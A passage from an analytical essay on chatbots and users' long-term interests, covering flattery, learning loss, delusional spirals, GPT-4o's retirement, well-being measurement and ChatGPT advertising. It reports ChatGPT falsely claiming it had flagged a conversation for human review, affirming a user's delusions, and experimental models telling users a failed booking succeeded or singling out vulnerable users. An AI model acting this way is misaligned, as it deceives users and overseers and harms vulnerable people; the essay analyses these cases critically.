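| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The hints mostly prevented the harm, but the tutor's large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam either. A company that judged the two chatbots by how many problems students solved with them would have thought both taught very well.

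*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested a more carefully designed tutor. In the study, 194 physics students at Harvard studied one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor that took them through problems step by step. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so we don't know how much the students remembered a month later.

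Adults at work can also learn less when they use AI, as the Turkish students did. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete a task using a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, and those without scored 67%. The assistant didn't make its users significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code, although they may have been keener to learn to begin with.

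Easy access can add to the problem. In the experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so asking for help may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company under growth pressure will want to make help as cheap and quick as possible.

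Outside experiments, researchers have to rely on correlations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in someone's practice record went with slower improvement among most users, but not among people linked to the teams for two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Elite programmers may use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising, or the contests, which don't allow AI, may select people who use it that way.

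AI companies cannot easily see these long-term effects in their own data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records show people applying the skills they have, with or without help, but not whether they are learning new ones. The paper also cautions that there is no proof yet that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### The heaviest users

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Newspapers usually quote this result, but it is a correlation. Participants chose how far to go beyond their five minutes, and some went on for nearly half an hour. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either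 causing the other.

Heavy users matter even if chatbots don't make most people worse off. The second of the two joint studies, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the conversations with signs of emotional involvement.

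An experiment that reports averages can easily miss harm to a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot made 1% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation, a serious change, and didn't affect anyone else. The average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a trial of a thousand people to detect. At ChatGPT's current size, that 1% would be 12 million people.

### Delusional spirals

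A delusional spiral is a long series of conversations in which a chatbot affirms and elaborates a user's false beliefs. Allan Brooks went through one in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands, and it urged him to warn government agencies. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts from these conversations in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

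When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was going to "escalate this conversation internally". It later claimed to have marked the conversation for human review. It could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. After he protested, the team sent a general message about AI errors that encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad answers.

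Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on the transcripts and found that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so the company had tools that could have detected the problem. But judging by usage alone, the company would have seen a man who exchanged a million words with ChatGPT in under a month as an unusually satisfied customer.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user who went to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven. Aven never came. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

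In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

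OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 in every million users are psychotic or manic, and that OpenAI's system flags all of them but also mistakenly flags 500 others, perhaps because they are writing a novel. The company would report a rate of 0.07%, although most of the people flagged were well. The system could also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable.

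Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users who develop psychosis wouldn't show how often ChatGPT is the cause. By common estimates, around 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 300,000 people a year if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would tell it about their delusions. If ChatGPT raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 30,000 more. Journalists could find 50 harrowing cases whether or not ChatGPT raised the risk.

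Case reports can show what a chatbot did, but not how often chatbots harm users. The Brooks transcripts prove that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion for weeks and falsely claimed to have reported it, and OpenAI would have had good reason to fix both problems even if Brooks had been the only user affected. To measure how often harm occurs, researchers would need to compare rates of psychosis among similar people who use chatbots differently, or among the same users before and after a change of model. Only the companies have the records needed for the second comparison.

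### Do people like what is good for them?

Several of these experiments recorded both what people thought of a chatbot and how they fared.

| Comparison | What users thought or did | How they fared |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or disapproving advice (Cheng and colleagues) | Trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again | Less willing to make amends |
| Flattering or neutral chatbot, three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Found the flattering one more helpful and felt better after talking to it | Slightly less satisfied with their social lives |
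| Warm or distant chatbot, four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Found the warm one more engaging, though no more helpful | More attached, no healthier |
| Ordinary chatbot or no AI for mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | Didn't think they had learned less | Did worse in the exam |
| AI tutor or physics class (Kestin and colleagues) | Felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor | Learned more |
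| Advice with or without personal information (Luettgau and colleagues) | Followed the personalised advice more often | Reported higher well-being |

Satisfaction was misleading when people couldn't check what they were getting, as with the credence goods described earlier. A student who sees a correct solution on the screen easily mistakes that for understanding it. The physics tutor and the personalised advice show that people can also like what helps them, so a company can't assume that a popular feature is harmful.

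Cheng's participants each tried only one of the two chatbots, so their ratings don't show that anyone would knowingly choose flattery over criticism. Better evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, in which most people picked the flattering chatbot after trying three.

People sometimes change their minds about a chatbot as they use it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. The ratings that companies collect after a single conversation would therefore overstate how much people go on enjoying a warm chatbot. Users of Ibrahim's flattering chatbot, however, felt better understood by it as the weeks went by. A company that waited a month before asking for ratings would have noticed that warmth was losing its appeal, but would still have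 concluded that flattery was good for its users.

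## Can a company measure and train for long-term benefit?

Many people would rather a company didn't try to measure or train for their long-term benefit. When critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). A user who had just lost a favourite model compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" (quoted in Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). On this view, no company should decide what is good for an adult, especially if it makes money from the decision.

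### Who should decide?

The best argument for following users' choices is that users know their own lives. A person with a bad business plan, for example, may have inherited a fortune and be pursuing the plan for fun. A company that misjudges users' interests also makes the same mistake with a billion people at once, whereas individuals' mistakes about their own interests vary. The company can also claim that whatever increases its revenue is good for its users, who would struggle to prove otherwise.

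The argument for following users' considered judgement is that the company influences their choices anyway, for example by setting the chatbot's default tone and deciding whether answers end with a question. In *Position*, a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training already makes such decisions. It measures success at the end of each answer, counts only the current user's satisfaction and treats the model as a compliant assistant. The company therefore has no neutral option. Considered judgement also still belongs to the user, but the company risks paternalism when it has to guess what that judgement would be.

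Users could reduce the guessing by setting their own goals and limits. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. OpenAI already offers controls for warmth and enthusiasm. According to Elgan, the company's version for teenagers has Study Hours, which turn on a tutoring mode at times the teenager or a parent picks.

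This seems the best of the three approaches, but it depends on people using the controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, found that few users use the controls they are given. People can also undo their own limits. Someone who sets a half-hour limit on Sunday can remove it on Friday night, when they most need it, unless the removal takes a day to take effect.

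### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days, after they protested. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that Turley confirmed that September that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

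In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. If 5% of users were paying at the time, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.

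Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Lai's smaller study of the August protest found that 27% of posts expressed attachment and 13% described relying on the model for work. Both studies cover only people who protested in public, so they can't show what other users thought.

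If OpenAI should follow users' choices, these people had a strong complaint. They had paid for the model, had months to try its successors and still preferred it. But a right to choose among products doesn't oblige a company to keep making all of them. OpenAI said it retired the model because few people used it and it wanted to focus on newer ones, and didn't claim to be protecting anyone.

Their considered judgement is harder to establish. Six months is far longer than most people spend thinking about a chatbot, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself. In Kirk's experiment, some people came to want a warm chatbot more while liking it less. But if attachment alone discredited someone's opinion, no protest by attached users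 could count as evidence that the model was good for them.

Evidence about how people fared would help settle this. OpenAI could have retired the model in February for a random half of its users and in May for the rest, then asked both groups in April how they were doing. Instead, it removed the model from everyone's ordinary chats on the same day, which ruled out that comparison. The effect might well have varied between users. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some socially isolated people could benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot, and that others could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

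### OpenAI's plans for adult content

In August 2025, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar", his example of something that would "juice growth" but conflict with the company's long-term goal. In October, he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December.

In the same week as the erotica announcement, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to help define healthy interactions with AI (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). All eight members later warned against the erotica plan, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access.

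Only the first of these fears raises the question of paternalism. Many adults who read erotica would endorse doing so on reflection, and they would also have had to opt in. But a chatbot that remembers its user and plays their lover every night is a different product from an erotic story, and nobody has good evidence on how it affects people over a year.

The danger to minors is reason enough to object. At one point, OpenAI's age prediction misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that error rate would have given up to 12 million of them access.

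OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble filtering out illegal scenarios, and that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Commercial pressure favoured caution here, perhaps because the feature wasn't expected to earn much. OpenAI promised to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release it. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

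### Ways to measure long-term benefit

The research OpenAI promised would need a way to tell whether people are better off. The simplest is to ask them weeks later. Anderson and colleagues recommend voluntary follow-ups that combine established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the particular decision a user faced.

Large companies are well placed to do this. In the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a feed seldom affected well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. In the earlier example, a chatbot that made 1% of its users much lonelier changed average loneliness by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small takes about 157,000 answers for each version of the chatbot. If one user in twenty replies, the company has to survey about 3 million people per version. OpenAI could easily do that with ChatGPT's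 users, but a university could not.

Collecting more answers doesn't correct for who chooses to reply, though. If 10% of users regret following a chatbot's advice, but those users answer the survey half as often as everyone else, the result will be about 5%. People who have stopped using the product are especially hard to reach, and their answers may be the most informative.

A company could also ask users whether they endorse their past use, for instance whether last week's conversations were worth the time. This comes closer to long-term interest as defined earlier, because it lets users apply their own standards. It fails when users don't know how the product has affected them. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot would have endorsed using it, since they didn't think they had learned less.

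Such questions are also hard to turn into a training signal. Social media companies ask some users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Training on those predictions therefore replaces one rough proxy with another.

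Long-running control groups avoid some of these problems by comparing what people do. The company withholds a change from a random group of users for months or years after everyone else has received it. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, and two cases in the workshop paper show that such short tests can be misleading.

| Experiment | Early result | Later result |
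|---|---|---|
| Facebook turned off some filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the control group after three months |

In both cases, a short test favoured the worse product even by the company's own measure. But a two-year experiment like Facebook's would have outlasted GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. A company also has to record something besides activity, or it will learn only which version people use more.

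Testing with simulated users is much quicker than with real ones. A company can have one model play a lonely person and talk to its chatbot for a simulated year in an afternoon. This can reveal how the chatbot behaves. Williams and colleagues, for example, caught a model encouraging a simulated user to take drugs. But the simulated person has no real friends or job, so any harm that appears in their life comes from the simulating model's assumptions about people.

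Well-being benchmarks run every version of a chatbot through the same test conversations. Anderson and colleagues want them to test whether a chatbot can sympathise with someone without endorsing their beliefs, and whether it entrenches a false belief over many messages. Companies could run these tests before every release. But the scores reflect only what the benchmark's designers expect to be good for people. If a benchmark gives points for disagreement, a company can raise its score with a chatbot that also objects to sound business plans. Someone still has to check whether users of high-scoring chatbots do better in life.

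### How "long-term value" became retention

This problem first arose in recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz explains that it gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the people involved.

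Zuckerberg presented this as putting users' "happiness and health" first (quoted in Gizmodo). The company's need for more activity doesn't prove he was insincere. At the end of January 2018, Facebook was publicising that people were spending less time on the site after changes to the feed (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*).

But the points didn't measure meaning. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an emoji reaction, including the angry one, counted five times as much as a like. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook that divisive posts were going viral. *It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes his example, a post about things white people say that drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people.

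Facebook's own researchers concluded that the change had made the feed "an angrier place" and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage in response, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company defended the change and pointed to the long history of partisan division. In 2021, however, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts.

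Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has tried to look further ahead. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system meant to increase "long-term user value", which they define roughly as:

Value = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Each R corresponds to one recommendation and equals 1 if the user comes back and stays active within a set time afterwards, and 0 otherwise. γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. The formula treats a user who is glad to return the same as one who wishes they could stop.

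Return visits come too late and too rarely to train on directly, so the researchers looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% then used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and following a trail from one image to the next, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors of this change. People also came back sooner after longer sessions. Pinterest therefore began to reward recommendations that led to deeper sessions.

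In an A/B test, this increased sessions with a meaningful action, such as a save or a search, by 0.36%, and time in the app by 0.10%. The team also tried penalising images that people closed within a second. Overall results improved at first, but longer measurement showed that users who were less active were drifting away, so the team set a shorter limit for them. Saving a recipe is a reasonable sign that someone wants to cook it, but Pinterest judged success by sessions, time spent and active users, and didn't report asking users whether the extra time was worth it.

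Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, see this pattern across the industry. Platforms recognised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and switched to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention. Companies use retention because it is the one long-term result they all already record, and because investors care about it. In the earlier example where users never noticed that the flattering chatbot served them badly, it kept them much longer than the frank one did, so training a system to maximise long-term retention would favour flattery.

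### Training on later outcomes

Even if a company collected a better measure, such as whether users regret a decision a month later, it would still have to work out which answers to reward, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. If someone had sixty conversations with a chatbot that month and regrets leaving their job, one of those conversations may have led them to leave, or something their sister said may have.

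Anderson and colleagues describe three solutions, from least to most expensive. The cheapest one scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, then scores each answer by how much it raises or lowers that prediction. If the predicted chance that the user will be glad rises from 50% to 60% after one answer and falls to 40% after the next, the first earns 10 points and the second loses 20. The most expensive compares whole series of conversations and favours those that ended with less regret.

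In the second method, the interim rewards, if done correctly, cancel out over the whole conversation, so they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But this holds only if the company also keeps collecting the real outcome and rewarding it. If it trains on the predictions alone, the chatbot learns to get high scores from the predictor even when the real outcome is no better, much as models trained on ratings learn to get high scores from the reward model.

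Training a chatbot on real outcomes can go wrong too. A chatbot can reduce regret either by helping someone decide well or by persuading them afterwards that they decided well. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to tell people that a failed booking had gone through. A model that talks to someone every day for a month has many more chances to shape their impressions.

For now, companies would probably do better to use slow measures to choose between finished models than to train models on those measures. They could give random groups of users different versions for three months, survey them, and release the version whose users fared better. A model has much less opportunity to exploit a survey used to choose between two versions than one used in training to adjust its behaviour millions of times. The trial would delay the release by three months, which is hard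 for a company to accept when it needs to close a funding round.

### Two proposals from 2026

Denton and colleagues at Google use "alignment myopia" to mean training models on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to the consequences. Their paper covers effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self. They call for new ways to turn long-term studies into training objectives, and for signals that cover whole conversations, months and years. Developers would have to balance immediate usefulness against later effects, and state whose welfare they are pursuing and over what period.

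The paper explains the problem better than the solution. It contains no training method or experiment, and it acknowledges that long-term studies are hard to scale and their results hard to trace to particular model behaviour. It asks developers to balance competing goals without saying how much weight each should get. Some of the harms it lists rest on speculation or early evidence, so a company that trained against all of them might remove real benefits to prevent harms that don't occur. It largely omits commercial incentives, though these helped make "long-term value" mean retention.

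The position paper by Anderson and colleagues makes a more concrete proposal. Every provider would offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised and tested for long-term well-being, and would disclose what each mode is optimised for. The default chatbot could stay as it is. Nobody would have to use the new mode, which answers much of the objection about paternalism, although Anderson and colleagues accept that labels and defaults can still steer people.

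Making the mode voluntary also limits what it can do. Someone deep in a delusion is unlikely to switch on a coach that might challenge their beliefs, and anyone who does can switch it off at the first unwelcome remark. Privacy is another difficulty. Under the proposal, follow-ups would collect as little data as possible, but the mode would also have to notice lost sleep, growing distress and repeated requests for reassurance, which would require monitoring the most personal things people tell it.

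The paper recognises that the best result for a user may be to need the chatbot less, and that companies' revenue and retention targets work against this. It doesn't explain why a company would build the mode anyway. A company that charges a flat subscription might, since it profits most from light users, but one that relies on advertising would lose income with each conversation its users no longer needed.

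## Does advertising make the conflict worse?

Advertising makes the conflict worse, but so far only slightly, because OpenAI earns little from it. At the end of August 2026, ChatGPT advertisements were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, about 2.5% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. The larger worry is what OpenAI would have to change to meet its advertising targets.

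### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models might favour sponsored content in their answers. OpenAI ruled this out on 16 January 2026, when it published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under these principles, advertising would serve the company's mission and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers would not see people's conversations, and users could turn off personalisation or choose a plan without ads. The fifth principle, "Long-term value", begins, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

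The first test started in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

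In May, OpenAI launched a self-service tool for businesses to buy ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate on 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 20,000 advertisers for late August. On 21 October, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries. The October count includes every advertiser that has run a campaign since the launch, so fewer may be active at any one time.

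In November, The Information reported that OpenAI had signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places ads across many websites, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT. The article, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, cites three people familiar with the deals. OpenAI's own system still controls the ads.

### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises a technical account of the advertising system that OpenAI published in October. When someone asks ChatGPT to plan a dinner for eight, for example, the advertising system runs separately from the model that writes the answer. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), then uses them to look for matching ads. A language model trained for the task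 also reads the conversation and suggests ads.

The system then checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. It removes duplicates and ads that break OpenAI's rules, and keeps advertisers within their budgets. An auction determines which ad appears and what it costs. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

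OpenAI describes its ad auction as "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to Lapis' *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (2026). In the usual version of such an auction, the platform multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits, and the highest result wins. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up. If a caterer bids $5 per click and scores 0.4, while a grocery service bids $3 and scores 0.8, the grocery service wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50 per click, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the caterer's 2.0. An advertiser whose product doesn't suit the conversation therefore has to bid much more to appear.

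Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. They can't see the search queries that OpenAI's system writes, and the company has no plans to report results for individual prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). This protects users' privacy, but it also means that advertisers can't warn anyone if their ads appear beside conversations where they shouldn't.

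The separation between ads and answers protects users if OpenAI has described it accurately. For example, a hot sauce company could buy an ad below a dinner menu but couldn't pay to have its sauce added to the recipes.

### What the separation leaves open

OpenAI still gains when people use ChatGPT more, since every conversation is another chance to show an ad. How much it gains depends on what advertisers pay for. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or used bids aimed at an outcome such as a purchase. In a hypothetical example, one user talks about their day for three hours and clicks on nothing, which costs OpenAI 60 cents in computing power and earns it nothing from those campaigns. Another user spends four minutes choosing a dishwasher and clicks on an ad that earns OpenAI $3.

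Advertising income therefore depends less on idle hours for ChatGPT than for a television channel, which charges advertisers per thousand viewers. The November deals also suggest this. A company with unsold ad space lacks advertisers, so it wouldn't currently earn much more if people stayed longer.

Being paid per click or purchase gives OpenAI a stronger reason to steer conversations towards shopping. Suppose a user asks how to fit their clothes into a small wardrobe. One version of the model suggests giving away whatever they never wear, while another also recommends boxes and hanging organisers. Neither mentions an advertiser, but if the second version raises the share of conversations that carry an ad from 5% to 6%, advertising income could rise by a fifth. Choosing that version for its income would break OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful. The architecture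 would not prevent this, because the same managers can look at results from both the chat model and the ad system when they decide what to release. There is no evidence that they have done so.

Advertising can also affect a company's choice of features. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format that OpenAI planned to test first while ChatGPT generates images. A company that sells this ad space has an extra reason to promote image generation.

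The pressure that ad revenue targets put on future decisions may matter most. Axios reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If the 2026 target refers to money earned during the calendar year, it looks out of reach. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue only reached $1 billion at the end of August, so it had earned less than $600 million from ads by then. It would need at least $1.9 billion in the remaining four months, nearly six times the August rate.

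The second target is much harder to meet. In August, OpenAI had about a billion weekly users, and ads were bringing in roughly $1 per user per year. If the number of users doubled by 2030, OpenAI would need $50 a year from each. It could get part of that from more competition among advertisers, which needn't harm users. It could also show more ads or make them harder to ignore.

The day after ChatGPT's ads launched in February, Battelle (2026) called them "harmless enough" in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* but pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats, objectives and ways of buying. In September, *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. ChatGPT's original answer remains independent, but the user is then talking to a seller's agent rather than an adviser.

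### Is OpenAI keeping its pledge on time spent?

The pledge covers only time spent, which is one measure of engagement. OpenAI could keep the pledge while trying to increase the number of messages or the number of days on which people return. The "Code Orange" memo of October 2025, for example, set a target for daily active users.

OpenAI also left the pledge out of its February announcement. The text under "Long-term value" describes how ads help people discover products, and the closing list of what "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and users' control, but not time spent. OpenAI does say in the announcement that the test puts the January principles into practice, so the omission doesn't amount to withdrawing the pledge.

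Usage figures alone can't show whether OpenAI is keeping it. People might spend longer in ChatGPT because it has become good at tax returns, and a company could try to maximise time spent and fail. The best evidence would be OpenAI's records of how it chooses between versions of its models. They would show whether managers see figures for time spent when they choose, whether anyone's bonus depends on those figures, and whether the company has ever rejected a version that increased time spent.

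Outsiders could run a weaker test by sending the same prompts from free accounts that show ads and free accounts that have opted out, then counting how often the answers end with a question or suggest something to buy. Comparing two groups of free accounts is better than comparing free with paid ones, because paying customers may get different models. If answers on the accounts with ads ended with a question more often, OpenAI would need to explain why. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out an effect from advertising, because OpenAI might have made the same changes for everyone.

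### The critics' argument

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the day the February test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she objects to OpenAI in particular running ads and to the kind of data involved, but doesn't consider advertising bad in itself, since models are expensive to run.

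Hitzig starts by noting that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, often because they thought it had no hidden motive. She calls the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Her premise is hard to dispute, since OpenAI itself says that people trust ChatGPT with important and personal tasks. Someone who joins now and sees ads from the first day may be more guarded. Long-standing users can stop OpenAI from using their past chats for ads, but they confided in ChatGPT when it had no ads.

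Her second premise is that advertising based on this archive could manipulate people. Keeping conversations from advertisers doesn't remove the danger, because the system that selects the ads can still use those conversations. If recently divorced people are quicker to buy expensive holidays, a system rewarded for purchases could learn to show them more holiday ads without anyone deciding to target them. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model similarly learned to single out the 2% of users who responded to harmful encouragement.

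OpenAI tries to prevent this by keeping ads out of contexts where users are emotionally vulnerable. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, cites both user trust and "brand safety" as reasons. Advertisers don't want their products next to a conversation about suicide, so commercial pressure should strengthen this particular protection.

The boundaries are less clear in milder cases. OpenAI's October announcement cited good results for WeightWatchers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Those ads may not have broken OpenAI's rule about health topics, because they could have appeared under ordinary requests for recipes. But a person asking for recipes may have an eating disorder that they mentioned months ago or never mentioned at all.

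Hitzig also expects OpenAI to abandon its own rules as advertising grows. She compares the company to Facebook, which once promised people control over their data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* treats this distrust as the main point of her essay. So far, the evidence for her prediction is mixed. OpenAI has quickly added ad formats and targeting tools, but no one has shown that it let an advertiser influence an answer or read a chat. The $100 billion target is the best reason to take the prediction seriously.

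In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Hitzig fears both a free chatbot that manipulates its users and an expensive one that only a few people can afford. She doesn't conclude that ChatGPT should charge everyone, and suggests looking at other arrangements, such as MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members govern how researchers may use their health data.

*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, rightly adds that users can't check whether training has tilted an answer towards a product. Labels don't solve this, because a label identifies an advertisement but can't prove that the text above it is free of commercial influence. The centre therefore wants independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who align the models.

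The other premise is that advertisers won't be satisfied with a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal is its personal conversation. Sponsored Agents largely support this, although OpenAI had hinted at them from the beginning, saying in its January post that people might soon be able to ask questions about an ad. So far, advertisers can converse with users through these agents but have not entered ChatGPT's own answers.

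### OpenAI's replies

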